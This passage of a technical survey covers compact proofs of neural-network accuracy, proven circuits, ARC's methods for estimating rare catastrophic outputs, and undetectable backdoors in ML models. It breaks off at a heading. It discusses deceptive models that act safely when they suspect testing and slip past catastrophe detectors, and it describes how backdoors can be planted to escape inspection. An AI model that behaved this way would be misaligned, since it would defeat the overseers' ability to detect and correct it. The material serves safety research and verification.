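The verifiers in the competition work from a network's weights, without an explanation of how the network does its task. Someone who understands a network should be able to write a shorter proof, because they know which inputs it treats alike and which of its parts hardly matter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively.

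Running a network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is, but the computation grows with the number of inputs, so this is infeasible for a language model. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no computation. A *compact proof* takes far less computation than running the network on every input and still gives a useful lower bound on accuracy.

### From explanation to verifier

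Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, who later applied the method to other networks, describe it in terms of a program V. The program takes a network's weights θ and an explanation E, and returns a number that never exceeds the network's true accuracy A(θ):

V(θ, E) ≤ A(θ) for every θ and every E

Researchers prove this inequality once, by ordinary mathematics, and then run V on a particular network. The inequality and the record of the run together prove that the network's accuracy is at least the number that V returned. The proof's length is roughly the amount of computation in the run.

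The inequality has to hold even when the explanation is wrong. Otherwise somebody could submit an explanation that merely asserts 100 per cent accuracy. A bad explanation can therefore produce a low bound but never a false one. To ensure this, V uses the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. A compact proof sets the unexplained parts to the values that would reduce accuracy the most, whereas resample ablation fills them with signals from other inputs.

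A proven bound on accuracy is usually an average-case guarantee, because accuracy is an average over inputs. A network with a proven accuracy of 95 per cent could still fail on one input in 20, and only a bound of 100 per cent would rule out failure on every input the distribution can produce. These verifiers calculate the bound by counting the inputs on which they can show that the network is right, so they also provide a worst-case guarantee for those inputs. They do not establish whether the network is right on the others.

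### Finding the largest of four numbers

In the main experiment, known as Max-of-K, a network reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. When K is 4, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. Each network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random seeds. On average, a network got 99.92 per cent of the sequences right and about 13,000 wrong.

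The researchers first worked out how the networks do the task. The attention head gives each number in the sequence a share of its attention, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their shares. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so a number five higher than another gets about 480 times as much.

They then wrote 102 proof strategies that rely on this explanation to different degrees. The table shows five of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

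| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group together the numbers far below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but bounding related quantities separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also avoid multiplying out several of the network's matrices | 2 million | 28.3% |

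The strategy in the second row takes about four million times less computation than brute force. It covers the sequence 7, 20, 50, 31, for example, by checking simpler ones such as 7, 7, 50, 31 and 20, 20, 50, 31. Because of the way attention mixes numbers, a network that is right on all the simpler sequences must be right on the original. The proof leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences unsettled. The network gets only about 13,000 of these wrong, but the proof does not show which ones.

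The third row depends on understanding one component, the *query–key circuit*, which determines where the attention goes. It is a table with 64 rows and 64 columns, and each entry scores how strongly the head attends to one number when another comes last in the sequence. The rows are almost identical. The main pattern in the table is about 620 times as strong as the next, so a single list of 64 scores describes nearly all of its 4,096 entries. The attention a number receives therefore depends on its own size and hardly at all on which number comes last.

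Without this fact, a proof has to check every combination of the largest number, the last number and a third number. The fact implies that any third number well below the largest gets very little attention, whatever the last number is. The researchers can therefore treat all such numbers as one case and assume that the head copies the most harmful of them. This cuts the computation about sixteenfold, but the pessimistic assumption is one reason the bound falls from 95.3 to 70.2 per cent.

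The fourth row shows how much the bound depends on keeping related quantities together. Suppose one part of a network contributes 0 or 10 depending on some number y, and another contributes 0 or −10 depending on the same y, give or take 1. The true minimum of the sum is −1. Minimising each part separately gives 0 − 11 = −11, because it lets y take different values in the two parts. Interval arithmetic made the same mistake in the small network with two inputs. Moving the second part's average for each y into the first part before minimising gives −1 again. In the experiment, this step doubled the bound with almost no extra computation.

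The last strategy in the table saves little computation, because the proof still has to multiply out the matrices that do the copying. Gross and colleagues couldn't find a way to bound that component with less computation, and they suspect this is partly because they don't understand how the network does its copying. They also found that proofs that rely on the query–key table having a single pattern tended to give tighter bounds in networks where the table was closer to that pattern. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if the bound measures how faithful the explanation is.

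### Small errors that add up

The query–key table is the product of four smaller matrices, each of which also consists of a main pattern plus small leftovers. A proof would be shorter if it could use the four main patterns and bound the leftovers separately. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound on accuracy useless. They call these leftovers *structureless* errors, meaning that nobody has found a pattern in them that would show how they combine.

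Suppose a network's output contains 1,000 independent errors, each of size 0.01 and equally likely to be positive or negative. If they all have the same sign, they add up to

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

But positive and negative errors mostly cancel, and the typical size of the sum is

√1,000 × 0.01 ≈ 0.3

If the right answer leads its nearest rival by 2, the chance that the errors overturn it is less than one in a billion. But a proof that bounds each error separately has to allow for a total error of 10, so it cannot show that the answer is right. The problem gets worse as the number of errors grows, because four times as many errors would quadruple the worst-case total but only double the typical one.

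A tighter proof would need a reason why the errors don't reinforce each other. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short reason that people could understand. The pessimistic assumption that the errors do reinforce each other is also partly justified, because in a real network they depend on the input. Saying that they cancel on typical inputs is only an average-case claim, and an attacker who searches for bad inputs is in effect searching for one on which they reinforce each other.

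### Other small networks

The Max-of-K networks lack the layers of ReLU neurons that make up much of an ordinary transformer. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that has 512 such neurons and adds numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had described the neurons' inputs and outputs but not how the neurons computed one from the other. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron.

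This explanation lets Yip and colleagues bound the error from the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve, without running the network on any inputs. They proved that the error is at most 48 to 70 per cent of the quantity the neurons compute, depending on the curve, while the actual error is 3 to 5 per cent. Part of the difference arises because the network has too many rectangles in some stretches of the curve and too few in neighbouring ones, so some errors cancel. They know of no efficient way to account for this. Their bound also covers only one layer, not the accuracy of the whole network.

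Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to settle a disagreement between two earlier groups, who had published conflicting explanations of how networks combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks with one hidden layer on the 120 permutations of five objects, which gives 14,400 possible pairs, and developed a third explanation that incorporates parts of both earlier ones. Their verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the right answer's lead over the alternatives. It then bounds how much the real network can differ from the idealised one. Wherever the lead is larger than this bound, the real network must be right.

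The new explanation gave a bound of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time brute force took. One of the earlier explanations, when turned into a proof, gave a bound of zero for every network. The new explanation also failed for roughly half the networks. When the researchers looked into these failures, they found that many of the networks didn't work the way they had described, which they hadn't noticed before they tried to write the proofs.

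Sparse autoencoders produce lists of a model's features that treat the features as independent, although they can interact. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (Manning-Coe, Read and colleagues, 2026) uses compact proofs to formalise how such interactions cause errors in the reconstruction of a model's activations. Crosscoders are a variant of sparse autoencoders that covers several layers at once.

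### Circuits with guarantees

A verifier can also help to find an explanation. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with a whole network and try removing its components one at a time. They place a copy of the network without the component beside the original, give both the same input, and use α,β-CROWN to check whether the outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. If the verifier proves that they can't, they leave the component out. The remaining circuit provably agrees with the network, to within that tolerance, on every input in a given set.

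They tested this on small image classifiers like those used in the verification competition, with sets of all slightly changed versions of particular images. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked agreement only on sampled inputs.

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold on the whole set | Proven circuits that hold | Time per circuit, sampled | Time per circuit, proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
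| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The proven circuits were only slightly larger, with about 7 to 30 components on average. So the sampled circuits failed because the search missed a few components that matter, and finding them took thousands of times longer.

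A circuit's score depends on what replaces the rest of the network. In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues therefore required the circuit to agree with the network for every replacement signal that a given set of inputs could produce. Circuits found with the usual fixed replacements met this standard between 33 and 63 per cent of the time.

Removing components one at a time may leave unnecessary ones behind. If one component adds a number and another subtracts it, removing either breaks the circuit, but removing both does no harm. Hadad and colleagues prove that this search avoids the problem if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Their two guarantees together ensure that condition if the set of replacement signals is broad enough, but sampled tests don't.

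The Max-of-K proofs by Gross and colleagues cover all possible inputs, but for some of them they don't establish whether the model is right. A proven circuit comes with a guarantee that has no exceptions within its range, which is limited to inputs close to chosen images. Neither approach has produced a guarantee that holds for a large model on every input.

### Testing explanations or certifying systems

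The Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), slides from a talk on the work of Gross's team, gives two main reasons to pursue the method: to measure how good an explanation is and to obtain formal guarantees about models.

The evidence for the first use is fairly good. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares four approaches to interpretability against criteria from the philosophy of science, and rates compact proofs highly because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. Jaburi also worked on the permutation study, so this rating is not independent, but the study itself supports it. Wu and colleagues repeated an earlier group's experiments on a network that could not have worked as that group proposed, and the results still supported the same conclusion as before, so the proof was a stricter test than the experiments.

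The method might become more useful if AI systems start writing explanations of other models. People would not have to trust the system that wrote an explanation, because the verifier's bound is valid regardless of the explanation's source.

A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low bound, even zero, is only weak evidence against it, because the explanation may be right and the proof clumsy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary when they turned the earlier explanation into a proof.

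The hope of certifying deployed systems has much less support. In the main Max-of-K experiment and the permutation study, the researchers could run the network on every input, so they could have measured its accuracy without a proof. Both tasks also have a known right answer for every input, which most requests to a chatbot lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe getting informative bounds for much larger models as an open problem. Addressing rare catastrophes would also require much tighter bounds. To rule out a failure rate above one in a billion, a proof would have to guarantee accuracy of at least 99.9999999 per cent, whereas the best shortcut for the Max-of-K networks lost more than four percentage points.

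Structureless error is probably the main obstacle, because it grows with the size of the network and better explanations may not remove it. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for heuristic estimates of these errors instead of worst-case bounds. Such estimates assume that errors are independent unless there is a known reason to think otherwise.

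## Estimating rare failures from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has built a research programme on heuristic estimates of this kind. It aims to estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, even when nobody can find an input that makes it do so. Unlike sampling, this approach uses the model's weights, so it can account for behaviour that no test has produced, but the estimate may be wrong in a way that a proof cannot be.

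The set-up includes a *catastrophe detector* C, a program that reads a model's output M(x) and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. For a distribution D of inputs, the quantity to estimate is

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

In ARC's example, M is an engineering assistant that reads project descriptions and suggests actions, and C fires if an action would do large-scale harm. C might be a group of AI systems that investigates each suggestion at length, so it would be practical to run during training but not on every suggestion after deployment.

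### Why a search for bad inputs falls short

ARC gives three reasons why a model may still fail after adversarial training, in which a red team searches for catastrophic inputs and developers train the model on them. Users may come across inputs the red team never considered. Some users will search for bad inputs with more resources than the red team had. And a capable model may avoid catastrophic actions whenever it suspects it is in training.

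ARC proposes to treat the red team as a distribution D over the inputs it produces. A team that finds no failures in a million attempts may still have had a small chance of finding one on each attempt, and ARC wants to estimate that chance.

Even a very rough estimate could expose a deceptive model. Such a model has to distinguish tests from real use, and it will presumably make occasional mistakes. Suppose that once in 10¹² inputs it mistakes a test for real use and does something catastrophic. No red team would see this. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident, so the rate for a benign model might be only 10⁻³⁰. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of a million in either direction would still distinguish the two models.

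This argument needs a good detector, and ARC acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to build one. Its default plan is to use a weaker, trusted model that gets more time, can question M and run experiments, and flags anything it can't understand. If the weaker model has even a small chance of catching each kind of catastrophe, the estimate remains informative. But if some catastrophic actions are certain to get past it and M can identify them, M can choose those and appear benign. False alarms can also make the estimate useless. If harmless outputs trigger the detector on one in a billion inputs, they will hide a deceptive model's failure rate of one in 10¹².

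### Passing a distribution through the layers

ARC treats M and C together as one large network whose output is 0 or 1. Sampling sends inputs through this network one at a time. *Layer-by-layer activation modelling* instead sends through a description of the whole distribution. In the simplest version, the description at each layer is a Gaussian (normal) distribution. It consists of a list of means μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. The method has four steps:

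1. Start with the mean and covariance of the inputs.
2. Where the network multiplies by a weight matrix W, replace μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Where the network applies ReLUs, work out the mean and covariance of the results, and treat the results as Gaussian. This is an approximation, because a ReLU never gives a negative number and a Gaussian can.
4. Continue to the last layer and read off the probability of an alarm.

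Among all Gaussians, the one with the right mean and covariance has the smallest KL divergence from the distribution it replaces. But a small divergence doesn't ensure accuracy in the tail. For example, if the input to a single ReLU is a standard normal variable, its output has a mean of about 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. If the alarm sounds when the output exceeds 4, the Gaussian estimate of its probability is about one in three billion. The true probability is about one in 32,000, because the output exceeds 4 exactly when the input does, so the estimate is too low by a factor of roughly 90,000. Sums over many units are usually closer to Gaussian, so a wide network should be easier to model than this example, but the fit is still likely to be worst in the tail.

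ARC's second method replaces the Gaussian with a sum of independent features, like those of a sparse autoencoder, and calculates the training loss by formula instead of from samples. It has a similar weakness, because a "lethality" feature could be highly informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing typical activations, in which case learning it would barely reduce the training loss. ARC considers defining a loss that is sensitive to the tail a major open problem.

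ARC also believes that the layer-by-layer framework has two fundamental flaws. The first is that it discards information about how the network computed each activation. For example, a network might compute a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) in its first layer, compute it again in its second, and output 1 if the two results agree. The results always agree, but if h is too complicated to model, the method treats them as independent coin flips and estimates the chance of agreement at one half.

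The second flaw appears with functions that we can't tell apart. Suppose half the functions in a family are 0 everywhere and the other half are 1 on exactly one of N inputs. If we can't tell which kind we have, a sensible estimate of the probability of a 1 is ½ × 1/N. But if the function is 0 everywhere, the probability of a 1 is zero under every distribution over real inputs, so none of them gives this estimate. The method could allow activations that no input produces, but it would then go wrong on networks that check their own activations for consistency. ARC concludes that estimates should probably come from summary properties, such as means and covariances, that need not belong to any distribution.

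### Three conditions at one in a million

An example in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how much an estimate can gain from structure. Suppose that the detector fires only if three conditions all hold, and that inspection of C, M and D has shown the conditions to be independent. If each holds for one input in a million, the probability of an alarm is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

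Sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ inputs to produce one alarm. Estimating the three conditions separately would take about a million inputs each, or three million in all.

If the three conditions always hold together, however, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 10¹². Even if all three hold on only one in a thousand of the inputs that satisfy the first, the true probability is 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Detecting this by sampling would take about a billion inputs, because the first condition is so rare. So three million samples can support the three separate probabilities, but the evidence for independence must come from elsewhere. Butler and Finelli had the same difficulty with independently written programs.

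The assumption is also most likely to fail in the most important case, when a model causes a catastrophe on purpose. The catastrophe requires all three conditions, so the model will bring them all about at once.

But ARC assumes independence only by default, and an estimator should drop that assumption when the network's structure gives a reason to. For example, the circuit (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃) outputs "true" on 1/8 of random inputs. Treating its two halves as independent gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but anyone who notices that x₂ appears in both halves can correct it without running the circuit.

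### Tests on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests several estimators against known answers. It uses transformers with one, two and four layers and an easily defined rare event, in which the model's top prediction for the next word-piece is one particular piece out of 48,262. The inputs come from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or strings of hexadecimal characters, with each piece independent of the others.

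To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then selected up to 256 target pieces per distribution, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each method a budget of about 2¹⁶ runs (65,536). With that budget, ordinary sampling usually doesn't produce the target even once.

Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling. Angell and colleagues applied this technique to a model's answers, whereas Wu and Hilton applied it to the inputs, sampling more often those likely to produce the target output. One method chooses each token independently, using gradients to estimate which tokens make the target more likely. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that have this effect only in combination.

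The other two methods used *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't need any input that produces the target. The better of them, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the model's final activations on 65,536 inputs and splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then assumes that the parts are independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which produces about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The simpler method fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

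If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (stands in for ordinary sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
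| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, pieces chosen separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

All four methods beat the constant guess on average. Importance sampling did best, and the Gaussian fit was barely better than the guess. But the errors were large. A method would have a loss of 1.48 if it overestimated every probability elevenfold, or underestimated every one nearly fourfold. Results also varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, the random walk's loss ranged from 0.55 on one distribution to 2.30 on another. QLD stopped improving when Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, which indicates that its independence assumption was limiting its accuracy.

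They remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a triggering input. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But if we treat the function as random, we can estimate the probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training on the inputs that sampling finds, while training it to lower an activation-based estimate might prevent failures that nobody has found.

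An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't know. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. They based their loss on the integral

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from p to q

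The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates. When α is 1.5, the penalties are about equal for errors by the same factor. When α is 2 and ε is 0, the formula is the same as Wu and Hilton's.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced an estimator that replaces one very unlikely event with a series of moderately likely ones. It starts with typical activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target, generates more like them, and repeats. If each round kept the closest half, 30 rounds would reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion (2⁻³⁰).

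The ranking depended on α. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized equally, the new method came first on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets. An auditor would usually prefer an overestimate to an underestimate, but QLD overestimates most for the rarest events, which could make it harder to tell a benign model from a deceptive one.

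The reference probabilities are uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured rate has a standard error of nearly 50 per cent. The new method may also generate activations that no real text produces. Parulekar and Liu present the method's estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds. Both studies concern single word-pieces in tiny models, but a catastrophe would probably involve a long series of outputs.

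### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC turned to a more concrete goal, which was to estimate a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that this is always possible with a "mechanistic" method. Let M stand for the model and detector together, with weights θ. Sampling 1/ε² inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. In the first version of the principle, an estimator G receives the weights and an explanation π of their structure, and must satisfy

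(G(θ, π, ε) − average output of M)² ≤ ε² × variance of M's output

The estimator can take only about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and the explanation π can be no longer than roughly the network's weights. This leaves a loophole, because π could simply contain the answer. The full version therefore gives the network a second input, a context c, and requires the estimator to do well on average over random contexts using the same short π.

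ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly it means that the estimator never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles what it has seen. Suppose that a network takes inputs of n bits, that a first look at its structure suggests an average output of 0, and that it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator uses 1 for those 100 inputs, keeps its estimate of 0 for the rest, and returns 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 when n is 20. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and an estimator given this explanation can return 1. The estimator may check randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

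This rule makes sense for a model that may be deceptive, though it would be unreasonable in an opinion poll. Such a model's good behaviour on tested inputs is no evidence about its behaviour on other inputs.

The principle alone guarantees little about rare events. If a failure has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the budget allows a million runs, the permitted squared error is about 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵. An estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, so it meets the accuracy requirement. ARC is also relying on the hope that a mechanistic estimator which is never worse than sampling will be much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

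The principle also has an average-case and a worst-case version, which differ in the networks they cover. The average-case version draws the weights at random and limits the error averaged over those draws. The estimator needs no explanation of the network, because random weights seldom contain any structure to explain, but it can be badly wrong about particular networks. The worst-case version is the stronger claim that a suitable explanation exists for every set of weights, though the estimator's accuracy is still averaged over contexts.

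An explanation doesn't help a developer who can't find it. ARC therefore has a third version, which pairs every training method with an explaining method that follows the training and produces the explanation in about the same time. At worst this would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

### Random networks and trained ones

The best results from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concern random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) extends the Gaussian method with *cumulants*, a series of statistics that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The algorithm tracks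 cumulants up to a chosen order through each layer, without running the network on any input. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the organization introduced the general technique in 2022 but discovered the details that make it accurate only after it set out to beat sampling.

The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate weight matrices with activation functions such as ReLU, and their inputs are Gaussian. For a fixed number of layers with n units each, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². The best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if the target error is small enough. The proof requires polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by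 a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the event became rarer.

This is good evidence for the average-case version in one kind of network. It also suggests that the structureless errors that ruin compact proofs need not ruin an estimate, because an estimate can account for how they cancel.

Progress on trained networks has been much slower. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer of weights is random and gradient descent trains the second. Tracking low-order cumulants is not expected to work there, because for some second-layer weights the largest cumulants may be of high order. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress on this case but no complete solution. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by an ARC researcher, says that the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial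 problem in which structure matters, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### What ARC still lacks

The first missing piece the overview lists is a way to find structure in a trained model and write it down. ARC believes that whenever a network behaves in a way that a random one almost never would, there is a structural reason. Its best guess is that explanations should be compressed descriptions. For example, a short program containing the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed would in principle specify AlphaZero, a game-playing network. But that program would have to repeat the whole training run, so a useful explanation would also need longer descriptions that take less time to run.

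Complexity theory limits how accurate any such estimator can be. Suppose a model acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a logical formula. ARC gives an example with five true-or-false variables and three clauses, each of which holds for 7/8 of all inputs. Treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)³, or about 67 per cent, for the share of inputs that satisfy all three, but the correct share is 20 out of 32, or 62.5 per cent. For large formulas, calculating the exact share is at least NP-hard, and computer scientists widely believe that even approximating it is infeasible.

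ARC replies that detecting a deliberate catastrophe doesn't require accuracy on every formula. If the formula is random, the average over all random formulas is a reasonable estimate. If training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, that average will be far too low, but the training process must then have used information that could improve the estimate. ARC therefore wants estimators that use all the information that went into the model. Such estimators would answer the objection if they worked, but there is no method for building them yet.

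Another gap is that nobody has a formula for the distribution of real inputs, such as what people type into a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn this distribution from samples, even though it refuses to learn about the model that way. Its reason is that training has optimised the model to look good, and may have optimised it to fool us, while the data hasn't been optimised to do either unless somebody has poisoned it.

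Even a perfect estimate for one distribution may be uninformative about another. To allow for distribution shift, ARC suggests adding noise to the training inputs or using AI systems to generate realistic dangerous ones. A uniform distribution over all possible inputs would include every input that causes a catastrophe, but nearly all of its prompts would be gibberish. A deceptive model could also wait for an input that it expects to see but the red team cannot produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048. If the distribution used for the estimate gives that input no probability, the correct estimate is zero and the model passes. ARC hopes to include the model's knowledge of future inputs in the estimate, but how to find out what a model knows is an unsolved problem.

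ARC still needs a precise function for the detector to score outcomes with, and the overview's author calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. Another tool, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, would flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason, such as a security camera showing a safe room because somebody has hacked it. Developers would then train the model to avoid setting off either the detector or the anomaly flag, which might catch a model that knows how to get past the detector. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture, and the author admits he can't explain how it would work.

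ARC also plans to train models against the estimate. This puts the estimator under the same training pressure as any other transparency tool, and the training may create a correlation that the estimator misses. This is one reason ARC wants to follow training from the start, adding to the explanation whatever the model learns. The other reason is that most cryptographers believe a program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that no efficient inspection of the finished code reveals how it works.

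## Hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection can find

The Alignment Research Center's worry about obfuscation comes from a body of theory about what anyone can learn by reading a finished program. The oldest result is Rice's theorem. If some programs do a certain thing, such as printing a particular word at some point, and others don't, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it does that thing. This is because programs may run forever. Suppose we insert another program, which prints nothing, just before the command that prints the word. The word then appears only if the inserted program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always predict whether a program will finish.

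Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether an inspector can find hidden behaviour in a neural network, because a finite network has a limited number of possible inputs and finishes its calculation on each. An inspector could in principle run it on all of them, so the obstacle is the amount of computation required. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* describes the search for a similar theorem about Boolean circuits, which are finite arrangements of "and", "or" and "not" gates. A programmer could rewrite any network that runs on a digital computer as such a circuit.

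If a circuit has n yes-or-no inputs, an inspector who can only run it may need 2ⁿ runs to find out whether it ever outputs 1. Reading the wiring could reduce the work, but the number of steps would probably still grow exponentially with n. According to *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011), most researchers believe the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the hardest circuits take at least 2^(αn) steps to check, for some α above 0. If α were 0.1, a circuit with 1,000 inputs could still take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰.

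Like the NP-completeness of verification, this concerns the hardest cases, which might be so rare that they never occur in practice. However, cryptographers can produce hard problems on demand, and whoever creates one has a secret key that makes it easy to solve.

### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied this to machine learning. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount.

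They call a backdoor *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, except by a negligible margin. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. In the white-box case, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes, the inspector gets the training data as well as the weights. The paper has three main results:

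| Models | Inspection that fails | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers from any training procedure | Black-box | One-way functions exist |
| Networks with one hidden layer of cosine units, trained by the random Fourier features method | White-box | Certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs | White-box | Finding a hidden pattern in random data (sparse PCA) is hard |

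The black-box result relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also depends on them, so the result is hard to dismiss. In a stronger version, even someone who reads the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. But the construction doesn't hide the mechanism that checks for the key, so an auditor with the weights might find that mechanism and know that something is wrong, without being able to trigger the backdoor.

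In the two white-box results, reading the weights doesn't help. This also limits formal verification. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network as robust to small changes in its input. If it often certified honest networks from the same training procedure, it would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which no efficient algorithm can do. An efficient sound verifier can therefore certify almost none of these networks, even the honest ones.

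*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box theorems apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The lattice-based backdoor is also weak. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the key can efficiently find more powerful adversarial examples than the key provides.

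Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for networks with many layers. The result requires that the first layer use fixed random weights to compress the input into fewer numbers, that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers. The trainer gets a secret pattern that can be added to any input while leaving the output almost unchanged. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are that close.

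Even an inspector with unlimited computing power can distinguish the honest networks from the backdoored ones only by a margin of about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the margin is 0.1, and an inspector guessing between two equally likely kinds of network will be right at most 55 per cent of the time. The two kinds are hard to distinguish because honest networks contain such patterns too, so an exhaustive search would find one in either kind. The only important difference is that the dishonest trainer already knows a pattern, and no transparency tool can detect that knowledge from the weights.

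The results for transformers are weaker. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work that built cryptographic functions into transformer weights. No efficient search, even with white-box access, can trigger these backdoors, but they are not fully undetectable.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

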